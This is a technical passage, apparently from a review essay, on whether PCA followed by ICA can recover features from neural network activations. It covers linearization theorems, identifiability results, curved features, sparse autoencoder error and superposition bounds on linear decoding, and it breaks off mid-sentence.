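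The ReLU is a mixed case because it equals y/2 + |y|/2. Its linear half gives H ≈ A/2, which is why the method still works. Its even half adds one large direction of noise, again related to the overall size of the sources. With 100 evenly spread sources, 10,000 bases and a rotation for B, the data have 100 eigenvalues between about 20 and 30, one near 3, and the rest below 1. Counting the eigenvalues that are clearly larger than the rest would give 101 sources instead of 100. The extra direction is nearly perpendicular to the signal, so keeping the top 100 components gives the right subspace.

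### An uneven B

With the step function, 100 sources, 10,000 bases and a rotation for B, the signal's eigenvalues lie between about 52 and 77, and the noise has a variance of about 0.4 in most directions. If B also stretches one of the noise directions by a factor of 15, the variance along it rises to about 82. PCA then ranks this direction first, although it contains only a nonlinear function of the sources. If B instead shrinks the direction of one source by a factor of 15, that source's variance drops from about 64 to 0.28, and PCA discards it along with the noise.

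When B is uneven, the number of useful measurements is often smaller than N_x. Enlarging a photograph, for example, adds pixels but no information about what is in it. Isomura and Toyoizumi note that such up-sampling makes B singular, so the original resolution sets the effective number of measurements. They suggest compressing the data until B becomes isotropic and using the smaller dimension as N_x.

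They also warn that the theorem can fail when there are far more bases than measurements. B then combines many bases into each measurement, which can cancel their linear parts or amplify their nonlinear ones. A complicated mixing may well need that many bases.

Measurement noise causes the same trouble as a stretched direction. If one faulty sensor adds noise with a variance of 100 to the example above, PCA ranks that noise above every source. Isomura and Toyoizumi therefore recommend removing measurement noise separately first. In their earlier work on natural images, they removed this noise, used whole images instead of small patches, and kept few components relative to the number of pixels. The outputs then corresponded to properties such as the category of an object. When they kept more components, they obtained Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges. These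 experiments suggest that the method can find meaningful variables in real data, but that its output depends on choices made before ICA begins.

### Mixing weights with structure

The theorem assumes random mixing weights. To see why, suppose that 100 evenly spread sources come in 50 pairs and each basis depends on only one pair. Half of the bases for the pair s₁ and s₂ are sign(s₁ + s₂), and the other half are sign(s₁ − s₂). With 10,000 bases in all, each function appears 100 times. The function f is odd, the sources are symmetric, and B can be a rotation.

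PCA gives 100 eigenvalues equal to 100 and the rest are zero, so the spectral gap is perfect. The two functions in each pair are also independent, because the lines s₁ + s₂ = 0 and s₁ − s₂ = 0 cut the square of possible values into four equal triangles. ICA therefore returns sign(s₁ + s₂) and sign(s₁ − s₂) as the sources. Each output has a correlation of 0.58 in absolute value with both s₁ and s₂, and adding more bases of the same kind would not change this.

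The method fails here because the nonlinear remainders are strongly correlated. A hundred copies of the same remainder add up in one direction, just as the copies of the linear part do. The signal's eigenvalues, about 67, are therefore only twice the noise's, about 33. Random weights prevent this by giving every basis a different mixture. As with Darmois's false sources, the failure can't be detected from the data.

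### Few sources and Gaussian sources

Having few sources causes similar problems, because even random weights can't make the basis functions varied enough. With a single source and no offsets, each step-function basis is either sign(s) or −sign(s), so 10,000 of them provide no more information than one. If s is uniformly distributed, PCA can recover only its sign, with a mean squared error of 0.27.

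If the sources are Gaussian, PCA works well and the error formula is most accurate, but ICA fails, as it does for any linear mixture of Gaussian sources. ICA can in principle separate nearly Gaussian sources, like those in the truncated normal simulation, but it needs more data because it relies on their deviation from a Gaussian, which is small.

### Too few samples

The error formula assumes that the observer knows the covariance of the data exactly. In practice the observer must estimate it from a limited number of samples, but PCA still works well when the spectral gap is large. In the step-function example with a rotation for B, estimating the covariance from 1,000 samples would raise the largest noise eigenvalue from about 0.4 to roughly 6, by Marchenko and Pastur's formula, which is still far below the signal's smallest eigenvalue, 52.

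ICA can need many more samples. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) studied how many samples FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, needs to find one non-Gaussian direction among d dimensions. Their data are Gaussian in every direction except one, where a variable equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability is added to the Gaussian noise. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't detect the non-Gaussian one.

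FastICA starts from a random direction. The cosine of the angle between this direction and the special one, α, is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. In whitened data of this kind, the measure of non-Gaussianity that FastICA optimises has no terms in α below α⁴. With 100 dimensions, α is about 0.1 and α⁴ is about 0.0001, so random fluctuations easily hide the signal at the start.

Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find the direction in its first step. In their experiments, they drew a new batch of samples for each step. With d² samples per batch, the estimate overlapped with the true direction no more than a random guess would. With d^3.2 samples, the algorithm made slow and erratic progress, and with d⁴ it found the direction within a few steps. Reusing the same batch at every step gave similar results.

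Other methods need less data. An exhaustive search could detect the direction with about d samples, but its running time grows exponentially with d. Algorithms that run in a reasonable time need at least about d² samples. Ricci and colleagues show that tuning the measure of non-Gaussianity to the data lets a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, reach this limit. Auddy and Yuan had earlier proposed a way to choose FastICA's starting point that lets it reach the same limit.

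For d = 100, d² is 10,000 samples and d⁴ is 100 million. For d = 768, they are about 590,000 and 350 billion. These scaling laws omit constants, so the figures show only rough proportions. The model is also harder than source separation in one respect, because all but one of its directions are Gaussian. After PCA has extracted a set of non-Gaussian sources, a random starting direction overlaps slightly with every one of them, so the number of samples needed may be different.

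Strong non-Gaussianity also helps. On patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA made no progress when the number of samples was proportional to d, but found a non-Gaussian direction with about d² samples. They attribute this to the images being much further from Gaussian than the artificial data.

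## Whether activations are close to a linear mixture of features

Isomura and Toyoizumi proved their theorem for data from a network with random weights. To apply it to a trained network, a researcher first has to decide which variables to treat as the sources, and then check whether the activations are close to a linear mixture of them.

### Where the sources could be

The sources could be variables in the world, such as the positions, sizes and colours of the objects in a photograph. These variables determine the pixels, and the network turns the pixels into an activation, so the activation is some function F(s) of the variables. Isomura and Toyoizumi's model can approximate almost any such function, but their guarantee also requires B to be sufficiently isotropic, which we can't confirm from the activations alone.

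The sources could also be features inside the network. Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer usually contains an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), a small network with one hidden layer. Given an input vector h, the block computes B f(Ch + a), where B, C and a come from training. If h is a linear mixture of features, h = Ds, the output is

B f(As + a), with A = CD

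This has the same form as Isomura and Toyoizumi's model, but the theorem assumes that N_f and N_x are equal. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden layer has 3,072 units and the output has 768 dimensions, so N_f is four times N_x.

With random weights, the extra hidden units would neither help nor hurt much. If the rows of B are perpendicular unit vectors in random directions, B keeps about a quarter of the signal's variance along each of its directions, while the noise variance per direction is unchanged. Leakage is then proportional to N_s/N_x, with N_x = 768, instead of N_s/N_f, so the smallest possible error for a step function stays at about 0.039.

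Trained weights could make a much larger difference. For example, two hidden ReLU units with opposite input weights compute ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Their difference is y, which is perfectly linear in the sources, and their sum is |y|, which has no linear part. Two entries of B determine which of these the output is. Random weights rarely produce either extreme, but training can produce both.

Transformers also add each block's input to its output, so the result, h + B f(As + a), contains the mixture Ds in full. This helps only if h was already a linear mixture, but h includes the outputs of all earlier blocks.

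Many interpretability researchers assume that activations are linear in the features, an assumption they call the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), starts from this assumption and adds a residual for any structure or noise that the features leave out. If the residual is small, the mixing is already linear and there is no need for Isomura and Toyoizumi's theorem.

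### Agreement between models at the final layer

One reason to expect linear structure is the way language models make predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models make the same predictions, their final-layer activations are the same up to a linear map.

Let x(t) be the final-layer activation for a text t. The model has a vector w_y for every possible next token y, and it gives that token the probability

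p(y | t) = exp(w_y · x(t)) / Σ exp(w_y′ · x(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The sum cancels when one compares y with some reference token y₀:

log p(y | t) − log p(y₀ | t) = (w_y − w_y₀) · x(t)

Now suppose that a second model, with activations x̃(t) and token vectors w̃_y, makes the same predictions. Then

(w_y − w_y₀) · x(t) = (w̃_y − w̃_y₀) · x̃(t)

for every token and every text. If the activations have M dimensions, M tokens give M equations. Stacking the difference vectors as the rows of two matrices turns these into L x(t) = L̃ x̃(t). If both matrices are invertible, x̃(t) = L̃⁻¹L x(t), and the matrix L̃⁻¹L is the same for every text.

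Roeder and colleagues call this invertibility the diversity condition. It requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, with token vectors that point in enough different directions. This is a mild requirement for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. The assumption of identical predictions is harder to meet. Nelson and colleagues report a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues, who showed that two models can make nearly the same predictions by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, without having similar final-layer activations. Predictions that are close under a different measure do guarantee similar activations.

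Roeder and colleagues tested their prediction on four GPT-2 models of different sizes. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model, reduced the activations to between 16 and 768 principal components, and measured how well linear maps could align each pair of models. The final layers aligned much better than three earlier layers. In a separate experiment with images, the alignment improved when the networks were larger or had more training data.

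The four GPT-2 models have different widths, which the original theorem doesn't cover. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such cases by showing that the models agree, up to a linear map, on a subspace of their activations. Linear maps preserve some useful patterns. For example, if the step from singular to plural is the same vector for every noun in one model and lies in the shared subspace, the step is also constant across nouns in the other model.

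These theorems concern statistical identifiability, since they compare models with each other and not with the world. If two models encoded temperature along the same curve, their activations would match perfectly, but neither set would be linear in temperature.

### Classifiers and the variables behind the data

Proving that activations are linear in the true variables requires assumptions about how the data are generated. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that the hidden variables form a unit vector z. Each class c has its own direction v_c, and within the class the density of z is proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tightly the points cluster around v_c. They also assume that there are enough classes with well-spread directions, and that different values of z produce different data. Under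 these assumptions, a classifier that minimises the standard cross-entropy loss has final-layer activations that are a linear function of z.

The reason is easiest to see when all classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class c against class c′ are then κ(v_c − v_c′) · z, which is linear in z. The classifier's log-odds are also linear in its final activation, and an ideal classifier's log-odds are correct for every input. Roeder and colleagues' argument therefore applies, with the true variables in place of the second model.

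So the linearity comes from the assumption about the classes. If the log-odds were a curved function of the true variables, the activations would be linear in that curved function. The theorem also leaves an unknown linear map, which ICA might not be able to determine. This could happen when many class directions cover the sphere evenly, because z is then spread almost evenly over it and its distribution looks much the same from every angle.

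In simulations with 100 classes and five hidden variables, a linear map from the activations to z explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. This dropped to 97.2 per cent with ten variables and 82.1 per cent with 20. With five variables but much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), the map explained only 65.5 per cent. Researchers expect a language model to have far more than 20 features.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained image classifiers on datasets with known variables. On one dataset, Shapes3D, linear predictions of an object's size had a correlation of 0.21 with the true size when made from pixels, and 0.99 when made from a convolutional network's activations. For vertical position in photographs of a real robot arm, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.71. The researchers tested only variables that can be laid out along a line, because networks may encode periodic ones, such as orientation,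 on a curved surface.

High correlations like these show that a linear map can recover a variable, which is a weaker property than linear mixing. Suppose the activation is (s, s²). Its first coordinate gives s exactly, but the activation moves along a parabola as s changes, and PCA would treat s² as another source of variance. The networks in these tests had 512 activation dimensions, enough for many such extra coordinates.

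### Mixtures that nearly preserve distances

A geometric assumption can also lead to linearity. A map is a local isometry if it preserves distances between nearby points, as rolling up a sheet of paper does. Liouville showed in the nineteenth century that a local isometry from a connected region of d-dimensional space into a space of the same dimension must be linear, apart from a shift. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) uses a result from the theory of elastic materials to show that maps that nearly preserve distances are approximately linear, again apart from a shift. If a map is close to some rotation near each point, it is close to a single rotation everywhere.

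It matters that the two spaces have the same dimension, because rolling up a sheet is a local isometry from two dimensions into three, and no linear map can flatten the sheet again. When there are more measurements than sources, Buchholz and Schölkopf therefore first unroll the data with the nonlinear encoder that best preserves distances, though they note that this encoder is difficult to find in practice. So near-isometry doesn't justify applying PCA directly to activations.

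Their other main result fills a gap in Isomura and Toyoizumi's argument. After PCA, the data are a rotation of s + ε, and it is natural to assume that ICA will tolerate a small ε. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove this for mixtures of the form

x = As + ηh(s)

where A is invertible, η is a small number and the nonlinear part h(s) is uncorrelated with s. This is the same kind of split that Isomura and Toyoizumi use. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, the function that ICA optimises has a local optimum near each true source direction, with an error proportional to η. When ICA finds these optima, the average correlation between the sources and their estimates is at least 1 − Cη², where C is a constant. For ICA based on kurtosis, the sources must also have nonzero excess kurtosis.

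This result can't simply be combined with the linearization theorem, because C depends on the number of sources. Isomura and Toyoizumi's linearization error shrinks as the numbers of sources and measurements grow, but C might grow too.

The near-isometry result also requires the sources to fill a connected region, with no gaps, and language may not satisfy this condition. A feature that is either on or off has a gap between its two values, so a map could rotate the data one way when the feature is on and another way when it is off. Such a map preserves distances within each part without being linear overall.

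### Intermediate layers

Interpretability researchers often study a network's middle layers, whose activations undergo further nonlinear processing before the network makes its prediction. Nelson and colleagues extend near-isometry arguments to these layers. They call a layer statistically ε-nearly identifiable if the activations from any two ideal training runs differ by at most ε after a simple transformation, such as a rotation.

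Let g be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the output. Nelson and colleagues assume that g is smooth, never sends two activations to the same output, and changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. They also assume that the activations fill a convex region, and that every ideal training run ends with the same output for every input. If two runs have output maps g and g̃, the map g̃⁻¹∘g takes the first run's activations to the second's. It changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², so it is close to a rigid motion, which is a rotation, perhaps with a reflection and a shift. The remaining difference is at most

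ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

In three dimensions, c is about 18.8. For ε to be less than a tenth of the diameter, L would have to be below about 0.000014, so the remaining layers could change small distances by at most about 0.0014 per cent. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, but the bound is for the worst case, and actual agreement may be much better.

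For language models, Nelson and colleagues use the final-layer activations as the output. But training determines these activations only up to a linear map, which can stretch distances. To conclude that two runs differ by a rigid motion, we also need the linear map to be close to a rotation, or g to preserve distances all the way to the predicted probabilities.

A further theorem shows that ICA can resolve the rotation left after whitening. If two runs agree up to a linear map and an error ε, whitening followed by ICA makes them agree up to order and sign, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε² for some constants K and K′. The theorem requires ICA to reach a sharply defined optimum. It doesn't require the components to be independent, so it guarantees only that the runs agree. To recover the true sources, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, that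 the mixing nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its data perfectly.

They give a moving white square as an example of such a mixing. Each small step to the right changes the same number of pixels, so distance along the path of images is proportional to the distance the square moves. But the path is far from straight, because once the square has moved by more than its own width, its old and new positions no longer overlap, and moving it further doesn't increase the distance between the two images. A nonlinear encoder can straighten this path, but PCA can't because it is linear.

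Nelson and colleagues tested their theory on pairs of trained networks. The table below includes the language model from their earlier comparison, two pairs of masked autoencoders (networks that learn to fill in missing parts of an image), and a pair of image classifiers. Errors are relative to the largest distance between any two activations.

| Pair | Reordering only | ICA | Best rigid map | Best linear map |
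|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

ICA achieved between 25 and 59 per cent of the best rigid map's improvement. The support for linear identifiability is more mixed. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, but its error of 0.131 is far from zero and only slightly lower than a rigid map's. The masked autoencoders match much better after a linear map than after a rigid one, which suggests that the runs differ by stretching as well as rotation. Part of this improvement may come from the linear map's extra free parameters, since the fitting and testing used the same data. Nelson and colleagues used only the final layer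 of the language model, so these results don't test the theorem on its intermediate layers.

In another experiment, they applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders trained on four image datasets with known variables. The modularity score, which is high when each component encodes only one variable, rose from 0.39 to 0.65. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. ICA did worse on compactness, which is high when each variable appears in only one component. It scored 0.40, against 0.59 for the best specialised method.

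They also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene, and it was tested on images from batches it hadn't seen. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.663 with the original activations, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random rotation of the whitened activations scored 0.679, so ICA's axes were slightly more useful than random ones.

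### Circles and curves

Other evidence points to features that are not linear. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) describe several such findings in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. In earlier work, Engels and others found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on artificial data and found "onion-like" features that don't lie in a linear subspace.

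Both PCA and ICA have trouble with variables encoded as circles. Suppose a layer encodes an angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). PCA needs two components for this one variable. If all angles are equally common, the pair has the same distribution in every direction, so ICA cannot determine which axes to use. A version of ICA that uses kurtosis would have the same problem with days of the week encoded as seven equally common points evenly spaced around a circle, because their excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction.

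If we count cos θ and sin θ as two features, the mixing is linear but the independence assumption fails. The two features are strongly dependent because their squares always add up to 1.

Models seem to represent many continuous variables along curves. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (Goodfire, 2026) describes curved surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, including one that represents temperature. An SAE feature for cold weather is active at one end of that surface and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other, but neither covers the whole range.

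Goodfire's researchers argue that sparse dictionaries are still useful for such structures if one interprets the directions in groups instead of treating every direction as one feature. They trained SAEs on artificial data with known shapes and found three outcomes, depending on how many directions the SAE used for each reconstruction. Each point could have its own direction, a few shared directions could act as coordinates for the whole surface, or, between these extremes, each direction could cover a region that overlapped with others. They saw the intermediate outcome in real networks. They recovered several surfaces in Llama by grouping directions that tend to be active together, without knowing in advance what to look for.

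Curved features also violate an assumption of Isomura and Toyoizumi's theorem, that the nonlinear part is spread thinly over many directions. A strongly curved feature puts nonlinear functions of one variable into a few directions with large variance, so PCA keeps them.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

If activations were linear mixtures of sparse features, a large enough SAE might reconstruct them almost perfectly. But the error seems to level off well above zero as SAEs get larger. Engels and colleagues studied this error in the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error vector, x − x̂, from the activation x, and tested it on another 97,000.

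The linear map explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance of the error, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part includes linear features that the SAE has not yet learned. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in middle layers across SAEs of different sizes but equal sparsity.

In layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with about 60 active directions per activation, the fitted total error falls from about 31 per cent of the activations' variance for an SAE with 16,000 directions to 22 per cent with a million, and eventually levels off at 18.6 per cent. The nonlinear error accounts for about 12.2 per cent at every size. These limits depend on the trends continuing for larger SAEs.

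Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the nonlinear error and on the rest. The SAE trained on nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well, and its features were less interpretable. Removing either part from the activations during a run still made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part removed.

Even a perfectly linear mixture of features can produce nonlinear error, so this error doesn't measure how much of the activation falls outside a linear mixture. Suppose an SAE has the right dictionary but drops every coefficient below some threshold. The error then contains a feature's contribution when its coefficient is small but not when it is large, and no linear map of the activation can reproduce this pattern. Dense noise in the activations is another possible source of the nonlinear error, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024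 to explain why the error levels off.

To test whether poor encoding caused the nonlinear error, Engels and colleagues kept the same dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for a better code. This reduced the error only slightly. But the search still had to return a sparse code, so it could also miss many small coefficients. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs in earlier parts of the network reduced it more.

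Even if nonlinear mixing caused all 12.2 per cent, that alone wouldn't rule out PCA. In Isomura and Toyoizumi's step-function example, the nonlinear part makes up about 36 per cent of the total variance, and PCA still finds the right subspace. Whether PCA works depends on how the nonlinear variance is distributed. This Gemma model has 3,584 dimensions, so 12.2 per cent spread evenly would put only about 0.003 per cent of the total variance in each direction. If it came mostly from a few strongly curved features, it could exceed the variance from many weaker linear features.

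## What happens when the number of features is unknown or exceeds the number of dimensions

Anyone who applies PCA followed by ICA must choose how many components to keep, even if activations are a linear mixture of features. Under the conditions of Isomura and Toyoizumi's theorem, the right number is the number of eigenvalues above the spectral gap. Nobody knows in advance how many features a language model's layer encodes, so the method depends on finding such a gap.

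### The spectrum of activations

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They summarised the spectrum by its effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

where p_k is the kth singular value (proportional to the square root of the kth eigenvalue) divided by the sum of them all. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if the data vary equally in every direction, and it is 1 if they vary in only one. It was around 90 per cent of the maximum for the outputs of MLP blocks and for the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. For the outputs of attention blocks, which move information between tokens, it was about 60 per cent. GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 showed the same pattern.

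A high effective rank doesn't rule out a gap in the singular values. In the step-function example with 100 sources, 10,000 measurements and a rotation for B, the gap is very clear, but the effective rank is about 83 per cent because the 9,900 small singular values together outweigh the 100 large ones.

In another, more informative test, Wang and colleagues kept only the leading components of the activations and measured how much of the model's predictive performance survived, compared with removing the activations altogether. To recover 99 per cent of it, they had to keep 96.9 per cent of the dimensions in the residual stream, or nearly 4,000 directions. For attention outputs, 39.1 per cent was enough, still about 1,600 directions. If this many directions matter to the model, the activations can't meet the theorem's requirement that there be far more measurements than sources.

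In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and varied the width of the MLP hidden layers from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They measured the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which roughly counts the directions with large variance. If a hidden layer followed Isomura and Toyoizumi's model with a step function and a fixed number of sources, this ratio would settle at about 2.5 times the number of sources as the layer grew wider. In the trained models it kept growing, roughly as the width to the power of 0.4 to 0.6, though with a lot of scatter. This isn't conclusive, because wider networks may encode more features. An entropy-based rank, which also counts weak directions, grew almost in proportion to the width, so most of the added directions had little variance.

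Both sets of measurements suggest that the eigenvalues decline gradually, as expected if features differ in strength. In Isomura and Toyoizumi's model, the signal's eigenvalues are similar because every source has the same variance. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) analyse a similar random layer but let the variances of its inputs follow a power law, with the jth largest proportional to j^−α for some α above 1. They prove that if f is a polynomial, the eigenvalues of the layer's output decay with the same exponent, apart from logarithmic factors. In a power-law spectrum with α = 1.5, the 100th eigenvalue is only 1.5 per cent larger than the 101st, so there is no clear cutoff for counting features.

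Power laws are common in language. Token frequencies follow one, and *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) uses this to derive a power-law spectrum for token embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's input tokens. *Spectral Lens* (2026), a method for monitoring training, fits separate power laws to the leading and trailing eigenvalues of language model activations.

More data wouldn't reveal a gap in a power-law spectrum, because the spectrum has no uniform noise level for a signal to exceed. When the noise is uniform with variance σ², a signal's eigenvalue separates from it if the eigenvalue exceeds σ²(1 + √q), where q is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses this condition to find structure in activations. Under uniform noise, with 10 million samples and 4,096 dimensions, a signal only about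 2 per cent above the noise would stand out.

Outliers can also create a misleading gap. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *ICA Lens* that language model activations contain a few dimensions with unusually large values and a few tokens with enormous activations. Suppose one activation in a thousand is 100 times as long as the rest and always points the same way. In a layer with 768 dimensions and otherwise equal variances, this direction has an eigenvalue more than 7,000 times larger than any other. Counting the eigenvalues above the gap then gives an estimate of one source. Liu and Han reduce the problem by dividing each activation by its length before whitening. Wang and colleagues exclude activations whose length is more than five standard deviations above the mean.

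### Keeping too few or too many components

If PCA keeps too few components, ICA can't separate the sources. In the two-microphone example, keeping only the first whitened coordinate leaves u₁ = 0.66s₁ + 0.75s₂, and ICA needs at least two coordinates to rotate. The best linear predictions from u₁ explain 44 per cent of the variance in s₁ and 56 per cent in s₂, which adds up to the variance of one source.

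Keeping too many components amplifies noise relative to the signal, because whitening gives every component the same variance. In the step-function example, a typical source direction has a variance of 64 and a typical noise direction 0.36, so whitening stretches the noise about 13 times as much as the signal. The retained components still contain the source directions, but ICA needs more samples to find them in the larger space. If one of the nonlinear functions that make up the noise is strongly non-Gaussian, ICA may also return it as a component.

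With too few samples, ICA can find components in pure noise. For example, whitening 1,001 random points in 1,000 dimensions makes them all equally far from one another. Each point then has a direction along which it stands apart and the other 1,000 points project to the same value. The excess kurtosis along that direction is close to 1,000, even though the data have no structure.

Liu and Han choose the number of components by starting with a target and halving it whenever FastICA fails to converge for most of the components. This gives a usable set of directions, but their number depends on the algorithm's convergence and isn't an estimate of how many features the layer has.

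### The limit on linear decoders

Under superposition, a layer encodes n features in d dimensions, where n is larger than d. PCA returns at most d directions, and ICA only rotates them, so at least n − d features have no component of their own even if every component is kept.

A simple bound shows how much this costs. Suppose that the features z₁, …, z_n are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the activation is x = Dz. A linear decoder multiplies x by some matrix V, so its estimate of the features is VDz = Mz, where M has n rows and n columns. Because the features are uncorrelated with unit variance, the total expected squared error is

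E‖Mz − z‖² = ‖M − I‖²

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of M − I. Since x has only d dimensions, the rank of M is at most d. There are therefore at least n − d perpendicular unit vectors v for which Mv = 0. For each of them, (M − I)v = −v, which has length 1, so together they contribute at least n − d to the sum. Dividing by the number of features gives

average error per feature ≥ 1 − d/n

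Shi and colleagues' survey gives a lower bound on the total error. With 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, this bound implies that the average error per feature is at least 0.81 of a feature's variance.

A decoder can meet the bound by recovering 768 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. If the feature directions are instead spread evenly through the space, every feature has an error of 0.81. In that case, no ICA output has a correlation above 0.43 with any feature, so at least 81 per cent of each output's variance comes from features other than the one it matches best.

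Shi and colleagues show that if each feature is read by projecting the activation onto that feature's own unit-length direction, the average error is at least n/d − 1, or 4.3 in the same example. This is worse than always guessing the feature's mean, which has an error of 1. The best linear decoder avoids such large errors by shrinking its estimates.

The bound applies however sparse the features are, but only to linear decoders. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features stored in one dimension as x = z₁ − z₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A linear decoder can explain at most half of each feature's variance. A nonlinear decoder that treats z₁ as active when x is positive and z₂ as active when x is negative is wrong only when both features are active. For p = 0.01, it explains 99 per cent of the variance.

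The bound can also fail when features are correlated. For example, if two features always occur together, one direction can represent both. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) looks for features that a linear decoder can read despite their overlap, using an autoencoder with 800 hidden dimensions trained on word data. A linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, which is still fewer than the number of dimensions. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

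### Finding the directions but not the values

When there are more features than dimensions, a setting known as overcomplete ICA, the data may still determine the direction of every feature. Eriksson and Koivunen proved in 2004 that the distribution of x determines these directions, up to order, sign and scale, if the features are independent, none of them is Gaussian and no two have parallel directions.

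The three features at 120 degrees in a plane show how this is possible. Suppose they are independent, with the same distribution and variance 1. The projection of x onto any direction then has variance 1.5, so PCA can't distinguish one direction from another. The excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction. But if the features are skewed, for example because each is usually zero and sometimes positive, the third moment of the projection at angle θ is proportional to cos 3θ. This peaks at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which are the three feature directions.

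Ordinary ICA would not find all three feature directions. If it uses kurtosis, it cannot distinguish between axes, because kurtosis is the same along every one. If it uses skewness, it can align one axis with a feature, but the second axis must be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 30 degrees from the nearest feature direction. To find all three, a method must allow axes that aren't perpendicular. Even then, a linear decoder leaves an average error of at least a third of each feature's variance, because there are three features and only two dimensions. Recovering the feature values requires a nonlinear decoder and a further assumption, such as sparsity.

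Overcomplete ICA is also difficult in practice. In 768 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, but there are about 76 million distinct third-order moments and 15 billion fourth-order ones. Estimating all these moments accurately would take a great deal of data.

### Storing features and reading them out

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that x = Dz. Linear accessibility means that every feature i has a linear probe, a vector b_i for which b_i · x is within some tolerance ε of z_i for all inputs in a given set. In the paper, this set is all inputs with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

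They then ask how many dimensions d are needed for n features. Leaving out constants, some of which depend on ε, the answers are:

| Way of reading the features | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoder | k log(n/k) are enough |
| Linear probes | k² log n are enough |
| Linear probes | (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. The other two are Garg and colleagues' own results. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports the idea of superposition. But the number of dimensions needed grows almost as fast as the square of k for linear probes, compared with only in proportion to k for a nonlinear decoder.

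To show that k² log n dimensions are enough, Garg and colleagues choose random feature directions and use the same directions as probes. With this many dimensions, any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, so k active features together add an error of less than ε to a probe's output.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the probes may differ from the feature directions. The matrix of products b_i · d_j must have diagonal entries close to 1, but its rank is at most d. Alon proved that such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is low. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every large subset of the features and use a result from graph theory to show that many pairs must interfere. For some probe, at least 2k other features then each contribute more than ε/k of interference. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so if those k features are active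 together, the total error exceeds ε.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe hardly helps. This matters for sparse autoencoders because the simplest type encodes with a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU.

These results are compatible with the 1 − d/n bound because the two measure error differently. Exponentially many features can be linearly accessible while the average error stays close to 1. For example, a feature that equals 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.001. A probe that is always off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, ten times the feature's variance, but thresholding its output at 0.5 would still correctly determine, for every input, whether the feature is active. A linear probe can therefore be good enough to detect a rare feature even when most of the variance in its output comes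 from other features.

The k² requirement covers the worst case, in which the features that interfere most are all active together. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features and random feature directions. Without noise, linear decoding stays within ε for every feature with probability at least 1 − δ if

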